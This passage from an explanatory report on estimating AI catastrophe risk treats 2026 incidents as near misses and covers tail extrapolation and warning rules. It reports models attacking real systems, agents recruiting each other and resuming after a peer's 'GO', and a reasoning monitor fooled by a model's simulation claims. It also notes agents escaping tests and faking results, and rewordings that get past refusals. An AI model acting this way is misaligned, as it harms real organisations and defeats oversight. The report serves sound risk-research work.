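But the misconfiguration only gave Claude the opportunity to attack real systems. Four different models did so, and at least one knew that its target was a real company. Each model provides some separate evidence about whether models will cause harm when containment fails. Together they provide less evidence than four independent events would, because one company trained all four and the same faults in reasoning recur across them. The four runs of Opus 4.7 are closer to repeats of a single observation, since the same model attacked the same company each time.

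Including the other developers' cases changes the count again. If Anthropic's four cases count as one event, adding the Hugging Face incident and the UK institute's case makes three events with different immediate causes, for an estimate of 1.4%. If the Meta and Google cases each had a separate cause, there would be five events, raising the estimate to 4.3%. Someone might object that all five stem from one decision to let powerful models practise hacking without their normal safeguards.

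The estimate also depends on how much people search for near misses. Anthropic looked through its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed an intrusion, and it might otherwise never have found its own. If the new searches doubled the share of near misses that come to light, the forecaster should expect eight under high risk and two under low risk. Four independent near misses would then be slightly better evidence for low risk, and the estimate would fall from 0.6% to 0.4%. Forecasters who set their expectations in a year when nobody was looking will mistake a rise in disclosures for a rise in risk.

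### Two readings of the same intrusions

The intrusions could mean either that safeguards and the models' limited abilities kept the harm small, or that the models already have dangerous tendencies and lack only the capability to do worse.

Several facts support the reassuring reading. Anthropic's models kept to their assigned exercises, did not work with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic and OpenAI had also removed protections that ordinary users' models have. OpenAI later found that restoring ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test by a factor of more than 100.

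That finding is evidence about safeguards, but the intrusions themselves are not, because most of the safeguards were missing. The models' narrow goals and other organisations' defences limited the harm. For example, a repository deleted the malicious package.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents changed within six weeks. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements as evidence of what Claude believed. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. Anthropic also found that Claude had been reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

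The most worrying evidence comes from tests in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, the internal research model's case seemed the most reassuring because the model stopped by itself. When Anthropic re-ran the incident, the model continued the attack more often than not, so its original decision to stop looks more like luck than a safeguard. A forecaster who scored the case in July would have had to raise the score in September.

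Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. One paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". Restraint in most agents gives limited protection when there are so many of them. If each of 1,200 agents had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack by itself, there would be a 70% chance that at least one would do so.

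If the reassuring reading is right and the tendencies are fading, newer models should behave better in the same situation even as they become more capable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This modestly favours the reassuring reading. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

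In the Bayes example, someone might think that any capable model will sometimes attack real systems when its safeguards are off. That person should expect the same number of near misses under both hypotheses, so four near misses would leave their estimate at 0.6%. OpenAI takes the more worried view and calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

### How Anthropic and METR judged the risk

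Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

The report argues for its rating through a chain of claims, some of which resemble steps in an event tree. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely. A third is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

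Readers can assign very different numbers to the same verbal probabilities. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of undetected misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would stop it, then the chance that undetected misalignment exists and safeguards would not stop it is 0.4%. With 5% and 50% instead, it is 2.5%. The chance of catastrophe would be lower than either figure, because the models would also need the ability and the inclination to cause one.

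METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

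METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's feedback.

A low rating based on proven safeguards would last longer than one based on a model's limited capabilities. METR's view corresponds to a small probability at the third step of the event tree (whether the model is capable of mass harm), which is the step most likely to change as developers build stronger models. Suppose each of the other three steps has a 10% chance. If the capability step rises from 1% to 30%, the score for a single intrusion rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,300, even if the models' tendencies and the companies' safeguards don't change.

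In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more internal data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

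### What the method still lacks for AI

Nuclear analysts could score a pump failure because they already knew the main routes to core damage. AI has no agreed set of accident sequences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 workshop paper, explains that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failures in advance, while general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their own errors. The paper also finds no consensus on the best current methods, even though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" ones. To anticipate the Hugging Face incident, an analyst drawing an event tree in April 2026 would have needed to include a branch in which isolated agents use a software store as a message board and recruit each other.

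The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In its June progress report, METR (2026) grades incidents on two scales, one for how deceptive the agent was and one for how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Analysts can use these scales to compare agents' behaviour across incidents, but they can't convert the scores into a probability of catastrophe, which also depends on what the agent could do and who would have stopped it.

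The workshop paper compares two proposals for a fuller analysis. One is to build detailed scenarios and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. The other is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. A network can account for a stronger model being better at several steps at once, which simple multiplication misses. But it needs many estimates. Ten yes-or-no factors that all affect one another require 1,023 probabilities, and the paper notes that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated ones.

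A third approach in the paper, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind them. This avoids precision nobody can justify at present, but two risks in the same band could still differ a great deal.

Forecasters also need failure rates for safeguards, which AI companies have only begun to measure. Anthropic tested its protections against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 29% to 100% for the model's filters and 9% to 99% for the coding product's.

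OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from the same incident, so this result probably overstates how well the monitoring will catch something new.

Safeguards can also fail together. One of Anthropic's new monitors reads a model's written reasoning to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would not have caught Mythos 5, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the attack as harmless. An analyst who multiplied the small failure probabilities of the model's judgement and the monitor, as if they were independent barriers, would have underestimated the risk, because the same bad argument defeated both. Rein warns that although current models leave plenty of evidence of misbehaviour, a model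 able to alter the logs could defeat every safeguard that relies on them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the measurements are still unsettled. Companies publish results on tests of alignment, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only better at the tests. Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that the field first needs far more published evidence. By that standard, the detailed accounts of the 2026 intrusions are more useful to a forecaster than the ratings.

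Finally, the systems keep changing. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and it was already testing two newer ones when it published its assessment. Both companies have also changed their monitoring and containment since July, so a score for the Mythos 5 incident describes a combination of model and safeguards that no longer exists.

Developers can restart a model from the middle of an incident as many times as they like, whereas nuclear engineers cannot return a reactor to the moment a valve stuck to see how often the core survives. If a model continued an attack in 70 of 100 re-runs, the developer could estimate the chance of continuing at roughly 60% to 79%, far narrower than the 1% to 30% range in the event tree. Re-runs can only measure steps that depend on the model's own choices, not how quickly a victim would have noticed or whether the authorities could have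 recovered. The model might also behave differently if it realised that it was in a replay.

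## Extrapolating from small failures to severe ones

Extrapolation needs only the sizes of past failures, whereas scoring a near miss requires a list of the steps that lead from it to catastrophe, and AI has no agreed list. Small failures happen often enough to measure, so a forecaster can fit a curve that shows how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger, then extend it past the largest failure on record to estimate the chance of a severe one. Hydrologists and insurers estimate the risk of extreme floods and storms in a similar way.

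### Heavy tails

The extrapolation depends on how fast frequency falls as severity rises. Human height has a thin tail. Some adults are 20% taller than average, but nobody is three times as tall. Deaths in wars have a heavy tail, so rare, very large wars account for much of the total.

The simplest heavy-tailed curve is the power law. It gives the chance that an event above some threshold is at least x times as large as the threshold:

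P(at least x times the threshold) = x^(−a)

The number a is the tail exponent. If the exponent is 1, one event in 10 is at least 10 times the threshold, and one in 10,000 is at least 10,000 times the threshold. If it is 2, those chances fall to one in 100 and one in 100 million. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. At 1 or below, the theoretical average size is infinite, so the average of past losses cannot be used to predict future ones.

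Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, explains why forecasters can fit only the tail of a distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big enough sample follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the ordinary values look like. One family has a fixed maximum, one has a power-law tail, and the third, the Gumbel family, lies between them. Forecasters still have to determine which family applies and where the tail begins.

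### What 25 incidents can establish

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 AI incidents in five years each caused more than $1 million of damage, and a forecaster wants the chance of one that causes $10 billion, or 10,000 times the threshold. To estimate the exponent, the forecaster divides each loss by $1 million, takes the natural logarithm, averages the 25 results and divides 1 by that average. If the average is 1, the exponent is also 1. Its standard error, a measure of how far a sample this size typically strays from the truth, is the exponent divided by the square root of the number of incidents:

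1 ÷ √25 = 0.2

| Tail exponent | Chance that an incident reaches $10 billion | Chance per year, at five incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 2% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05% |
| 1.2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.008% |
| 1.4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001% |

The chance varies by a factor of 40 within one standard error (0.8 to 1.2) and by a factor of about 1,600 within two. The forecaster would need about 700 incidents to reduce the factor of 40 to 2.

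Even these ranges assume that the power law holds at all sizes above the threshold. With 25 incidents and an exponent of 1, the largest incident would typically be about 37 times the threshold. The forecast event is 270 times larger than that, and there are no observations in between to show whether the power law still holds.

### A case with thousands of events

Terrorism has a much longer record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to assess how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given all the others. The September 11 attacks killed 2,749 people in New York, while the next largest event killed about 500.

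Above a threshold of 10 deaths, a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4 fits the attacks well. (Clauset and Woodard give the exponent as 2.4 because they describe the chance of an exact size rather than that size or more.) Under this power law, an attack above the threshold has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. With roughly 1,000 such attacks, the chance of at least one that large is about 32%. Clauset and Woodard's full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in the exponent, gives 30%.

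Two other heavy-tailed curves fitted the same attacks about as well and gave probabilities of 19% and 11%. Letting the threshold vary raised the power-law estimate to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), an earlier paper that Clauset co-wrote, concluded that small and large attacks follow a single distribution. If so, the September 11 attacks were not an outlier, and data on small attacks can help estimate the probability of very large ones.

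Forecasting the next decade was harder, and the result depended more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve. If attacks continued at their 2007 level, the three curves gave a 19% to 46% chance of another attack this large between 2012 and 2021. The range was 4% to 12% with a fifth as many attacks, and 64% to 94% with five times as many.

Other statisticians replied in the same journal, under the shared title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. For bombings, Clauset and Woodard's method gave a 37% chance of an attack this large. Their method fits the many mid-sized attacks closely but can miss the few largest ones. When Mohler (2013) fitted a separate line to the 43 deadliest bombings, the chance fell to about 4%, though he acknowledged that 40 to 50 events may be too few to estimate the tail of the distribution. He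 also noted that a power law sets no upper limit on deaths, and asked whether an attack with a knife or a gun could ever kill 10,000 people.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated attacks, for which they knew the true probability. In two of the six set-ups, the method's 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

White (2013) used American presidents to illustrate how human behaviour can shift. Assassins killed no president before 1865, but killed three of the ten who held office from then until 1901. A forecaster in 1864 would have predicted no assassinations over the next 40 years, and a forecaster in 1902 would have predicted about five in the 20th century, but there was only one.

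In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the simple power law, arguing that more flexible curves can overfit. They also conceded that there is no clear statistical way to choose between tail models that disagree. The models' estimates for bombings thus still differed ninefold, even though they drew on a record hundreds of times longer than the list of serious AI intrusions.

### AI incident records are too coarse

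The terrorism researchers could count deaths, and 500 deaths is five times as many as 100. By contrast, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, treats the tracker's severity ratings as ordinal. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so a curve fitted to such ratings cannot be extended to a million deaths.

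There are also few severe incidents to fit. Abraham and colleagues found that 96% of their self-driving car incidents were rated negligible or minor, and only three were rated substantial. With three events, the standard error of the fitted exponent is 58% of its value, even without accounting for biased reporting.

Researchers can produce more data by testing models directly. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors made by 21 open models. For 17 of them, severe errors were more common than a thin-tailed exponential curve would predict, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any model. The scale had only eight levels above zero, so it could not show how the tail behaves beyond the worst grade.

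Another option is to borrow a curve from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with data on, for example, ordinary warehouse robots and adding a small chance of an extreme failure by an AI-driven one. Until there are data on such failures, experts choose that chance and how heavy the tail is. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 1% raises the forecast of extreme failures tenfold, so the severe end of the curve comes from expert opinion.

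### Forecasting rare responses from a small test

Developers can also ask a language model the same question thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, used such repeated sampling to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a specified bad response. A model may refuse two queries on the first try, even if one would produce the bad response once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

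The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. If the scores' tail belongs to the Gumbel family, the points lie close to a straight line, which the forecaster extends. An invented test of 1,000 queries shows the effect:

| Rarity of the query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
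|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

The worst query in the test fails only once in 100 attempts, yet the line predicts that 100,000 queries would include one that fails about a third of the time. (On this scale, each tenfold increase in rarity halves the exponent: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻², 10⁻¹, 10⁻⁰·⁵.)

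For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects in the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked them against larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

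Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Many of those misses were harmless because the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny. A simpler model, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

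A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler forecasting model.

The method can also estimate the chance of at least one bad response across a whole deployment, which can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

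In a second experiment, the team varied the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler forecasting model. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it has real tools.

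All these results depend on test queries and deployment queries coming from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues ensured by drawing both from one pool. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 900, while forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a service that receives a billion would require a factor of a million. The models were 2024 versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, and the forecasts may not be as accurate for the agents involved in the 2026 intrusions.

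### What later work has added

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

A forecast can be too low because the test contains no examples of the most dangerous kind of prompt. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts would miss them all about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would include at least one about 94% of the time. When the test misses them, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits. A forecast can also be too low because the tail curves upwards beyond the range the test covered.

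Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large mock deployment, then trained the model so that the test predicted the deployment. On new tasks, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a game where a language model guards a password, and by a factor of 14 for an agent crossing a grid with traps. The typical error therefore fell by factors of roughly eight and four.

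Training can make a model's rare failures easier to forecast by making the model worse. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks changes that would raise a task's risk score, and worst-case risk fell in both settings. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the training needs examples of the rare failures it is meant to make predictable.

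Other researchers have reduced the sampling needed to measure the inputs to such forecasts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a model less safe, sampled its responses, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another sampling method whose estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

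Both of those methods need access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used only the model's responses, so they could test two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They broke a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one response in ten is long, one in ten of those is very long, and one in ten of those is extremely long, then 1 in 1,000 responses is extremely long. The method can work with as few as 200 queries. But they measured only excessive length in the commercial models, and they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution. They warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

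Developers can test a new model under conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations and letting the model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) points out that developers can then publish expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with the rates observed afterwards. Few forecasts in this field can be checked so directly. But according to Eshra and colleagues, the approach loses precision when events are rare enough, and agents that use tools are the hardest to simulate.

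### When large failures have different causes

All these methods assume that severe failures are larger versions of small ones. Workplace safety experts have argued about this assumption for decades. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

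Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that many fatal accidents have causes that seldom produce minor injuries. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

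The triangle still has some support. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore, who studied more than 25,000 US mining establishments, reported in 2018 that lower-severity incidents at a site helped predict deaths there. This is evidence that minor and fatal accidents are linked, but it doesn't establish a fixed ratio between them.

A hypothetical factory shows how the ratio can mislead. Each year, slips and cuts cause 290 minor injuries and an average of 0.1 deaths, while gas leaks cause 10 minor injuries and 0.9 deaths. Overall, there are 300 minor injuries per death. If the company halves the slips and cuts, minor injuries fall to 155. Applying the ratio gives 0.52 deaths a year, but the actual average is 0.95 because the company has done nothing about the leaks.

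Like slips and cuts in workplace injury records, fraud and scams in the AI record often have different causes from the most severe events. A forecaster can reduce this problem by fitting the curve only to incidents that share a cause with the catastrophe in question, but that leaves far fewer incidents to fit.

### Thresholds and adversaries

The curve can also change when a system gains a new ability. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system that causes no loss until some quantity, such as computing power or the strength of attacks on it, crosses a threshold. The system then jumps to a state in which losses can be very large. In this model, the chance of a catastrophic loss depends on the chance of crossing the threshold.

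The paper is purely theoretical, and its assumptions do not fit together well. In its main proof, losses grow without limit as the system approaches the threshold from above, but in its worked example, they grow as the system moves further past the threshold. Even without the proof, if every past system was below the threshold, past losses contain no information about how large the losses above it would be.

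A forecaster in that position has to forecast the models' ability to cause harm instead of the losses. Suppose a model becomes able to cause mass harm at a score of 100 on some test. Today's best model scores 80, and the forecast for next year's best model is a normal distribution with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10. The chance of crossing the threshold next year is then about 16%, even though no losses have been recorded. The hardest part of making such a forecast is determining which score marks the threshold.

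Finally, real attackers may adjust their queries to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, but their simulated attackers did not adjust. Angell and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain by rewording a request. For one harmful request, Phi-4, another small open model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance to 19%.

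Suppose that 25 of 26 wordings almost never work and the other works 10% of the time. Someone who picks a wording at random succeeds about 0.4% of the time. An attacker who has found the weak wording succeeds 10% of the time, which gives a 99.5% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If that attacker shares the wording online, the distribution of queries changes, and a forecast made from last month's queries no longer applies.

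## Building and testing warning rules

A forecast can go out of date within weeks when models, safeguards or attackers change, so developers and regulators also want a signal that danger is rising. A warning rule gives that signal when chosen indicators cross set thresholds. A simple rule might be to alert the regulator if agents escape their test environment more than once in a quarter.

A warning rule can fail by raising no alarm before an event (a missed event) or by raising one when no event follows (a false alarm). Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed events but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

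People usually design warning rules by looking at what came before past events. With few events and many possible indicators, this easily leads to overfitting, where the rule matches coincidences in the past data. Such a rule explains past events well but predicts new ones badly.

### Perfect rules from coin flips

Suppose a forecaster has records of ten quarters, five with a serious near miss and five without. The forecaster also has 40 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer released a new model or replaced its head of security. None is related to near misses, so each is effectively a coin flip in every quarter. The forecaster tries each indicator and its opposite, alone or in pairs joined by "and" or "or", looking for a rule that sorts all ten quarters correctly.

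There are 80 rules with a single indicator (40 indicators and their opposites). Each has a 1 in 2 chance of being right about any one quarter, so the expected number of perfect rules is

80 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.08

The 40 indicators form 780 pairs. Each pair allows four combinations of indicators and opposites, and two ways to join them, which makes 6,240 rules. A rule of the form "A and B" raises an alarm a quarter of the time, so it is right about a near-miss quarter with probability 1/4 and about a quiet one with probability 3/4. For "A or B" these probabilities swap. Either way, the expected number of perfect rules is

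6,240 × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4)⁵ = 1.45

The forecaster should therefore expect about 1.5 perfect rules even if the indicators have no predictive value. Perfect rules tend to cluster, because a small change to one often produces another, but the chance of finding at least one is still about 55%. About 25 more rules would get nine of the ten quarters right.

The best-scoring rule might be "a developer released a new model and did not replace its head of security". In later quarters, the rule would raise an alarm before 25% of near misses and in 25% of quiet periods. An alarm would therefore not help predict near misses, even though it would be easy to invent a reason why that combination is dangerous.

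More cases would help a great deal. With ten near misses and ten quiet quarters, the expected number of rules that fit perfectly by chance falls to 0.0004. Forecasters can't choose how many near misses occur, but they can consider fewer indicators. With five indicators instead of 40, the expected number for the original ten quarters would be only 0.03. The count of indicators has to include those the forecaster tried and dropped, as well as those in the final rule.

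### Evidence from banking crises

Economists have built warning rules for banking crises for decades, and they have enough crises on record to test them. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) used data on 22 crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. Its models estimated the chance that a crisis would begin five to twelve quarters later, which would give governments at least a year to act.

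The simplest model was a logit, which gives each indicator a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The others were machine-learning methods that can fit far more complicated patterns. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the data.

Beutel and colleagues scored each model as 1 minus the share of pre-crisis quarters it missed, minus the share of quiet quarters in which it raised a false alarm. A perfect model scores 1, a rule that always or never raises the alarm scores 0, and a model that does worse than such a rule scores below 0. The table gives the scores with all ten indicators.

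| Model | Score on the data used to fit it | Score on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Three of the four machine-learning models fitted the past data almost perfectly but forecast no better than the naive rule. The logit had the worst fit to the past data but made the best forecasts.

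To test the models on later data, the team refitted each one every quarter from mid-2005 to the end of 2016, using only information available at the time. A forecast made in early 2006 could generally use data only up to early 2003, because nobody yet knew whether the quarters since then would be followed by a crisis. Likewise, AI forecasters building a rule meant to give three years' warning can't yet count last year as a quiet year.

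A near-perfect fit should have raised suspicion. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 80% in half of all quarters and 20% in the other half. Even a forecaster who knew each quarter's probability and raised an alarm whenever it was 80% would miss a fifth of the crises and raise false alarms in a fifth of the quiet quarters, for a score of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 under these conditions has partly fitted random variation in its data.

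The logit model raised an alarm in 45 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters in the later data, and gave false alarms in 35 of the 241 quiet quarters. It would have warned many countries of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The indicators that mattered most were a large current account deficit (a country spending more abroad than it earns there), unusually high credit, high house prices and high investment. Economists already had reasons to think each of these makes banks vulnerable. For instance, when house prices fall after a boom paid for with debt, borrowers can't repay and banks lose money.

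This success is weaker evidence than 60 quarters would normally provide, because most of those quarters preceded the same global crisis. When the team reversed the test, fitting the logit to data from mid-2005 onwards and using it to identify earlier crises, the score fell to 0.27. A rule learned mainly from one cluster of connected events may not work well for others. The logit also scored below zero on later data when given only general economic indicators such as growth and inflation, so a simple model can still fail if its indicators are poorly chosen.

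Other studies have favoured machine learning. Two earlier ones preferred random forests, but they relied on cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest. Beutel and colleagues argue that this exaggerates accuracy when neighbouring quarters and countries resemble each other, because the model has been fitted to cases much like the hidden ones. A third study tested its models on later data and still found that most machine-learning methods beat the logit. But more than 95% of its pre-crisis quarters fell in the test period, so its first forecasts depended on a handful of cases.

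Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England later used a much longer record, covering 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, and found that most machine-learning models did beat the logit on new data. The two groups' results may differ partly because flexible models need more data. AI forecasters have far less data than either group had.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A model that estimates probabilities still needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Modelers usually try many thresholds on past data and keep the one that would have worked best. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, argue for setting the threshold beforehand, based on how harmful a missed crisis would be compared with a false alarm.

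Suppose a missed event costs four times as much as a false alarm, and the probability of the event is p. Staying silent has an expected cost of 4 × p, because the event may happen. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), because it may not. The alarm is the better choice when

4p > 1 − p, so p > 1/5

The threshold is therefore 20%. In general, it is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed event. The calculation uses no data on past events, so the threshold can't be overfit to them.

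Sarlin and von Schweinitz compared the two approaches on a published model of financial crises in 28 countries. With the same four-to-one weighting, the tuned threshold varied between about 13% and 28% as new data arrived from 2005 to 2009. A government could have seen an alarm start or stop even though nothing in its economy had changed.

Fixing the threshold beforehand also improved forecasts for later data, but only modestly. On a scale where 0 is no better than a naive rule and 1 is perfect, the average gain was about 0.03 when missed crises were treated as worse than false alarms. Weighting the two errors by their severity when fitting the model gained about 0.1. In simulations, the fixed threshold beat the tuned one only slightly more than half the time, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A tuned threshold does slightly better when its error happens to suit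 the next few years, but it loses more when the error goes the other way. Tuning also made a model look useful on purely random data, and this effect shrank only with more observations.

Stability is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy to use fixed thresholds. Using them also assumes that the model's probabilities are about right. If a model gives 20% when the true chance is 2%, a correctly derived threshold can still trigger the wrong action. Nobody has checked any model's probabilities of AI catastrophe, so in this field the formula mainly helps forecasters see where they disagree about costs.

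The formula also assumes that acting on a correct alarm loses nothing and always prevents the catastrophe. In the earlier example, a pause lost 1 unit and halved the risk of a catastrophe that would lose 1,000, so the threshold was 0.2%. The simple formula gives 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, because it assumes the pause would remove the whole risk.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a rule detects 90% of events and raises a false alarm in only 5% of quiet years, which would be better than the banking logit on both counts. If the base rate is 1% a year, then 1,000 years would on average include

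- 10 years with an event, of which the rule detects 9
- 990 quiet years, in which it raises 49.5 false alarms

Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms, about 15%, are real. An alarm raises the probability of an event from 1% to 15%, but people who respond to it will usually find that nothing happens. With a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

The banking logit did better in this respect because crises were common in the years it was tested on. A fifth of the quarters in those years preceded a crisis, and 45 of its 80 alarms (56%) were right. Over the whole record from 1970, about a tenth of quarters preceded a crisis. At that base rate, with the same error rates, only about 35% of its alarms would have been right.

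Whether a 15% chance justifies action depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, action is justified only when the chance is above 20%, so it would be better to ignore the rule. Over the 1,000 years, following it would lead to 53.5 units of harm, 49.5 from false alarms and 4 from the missed event, compared with 40 from doing nothing.

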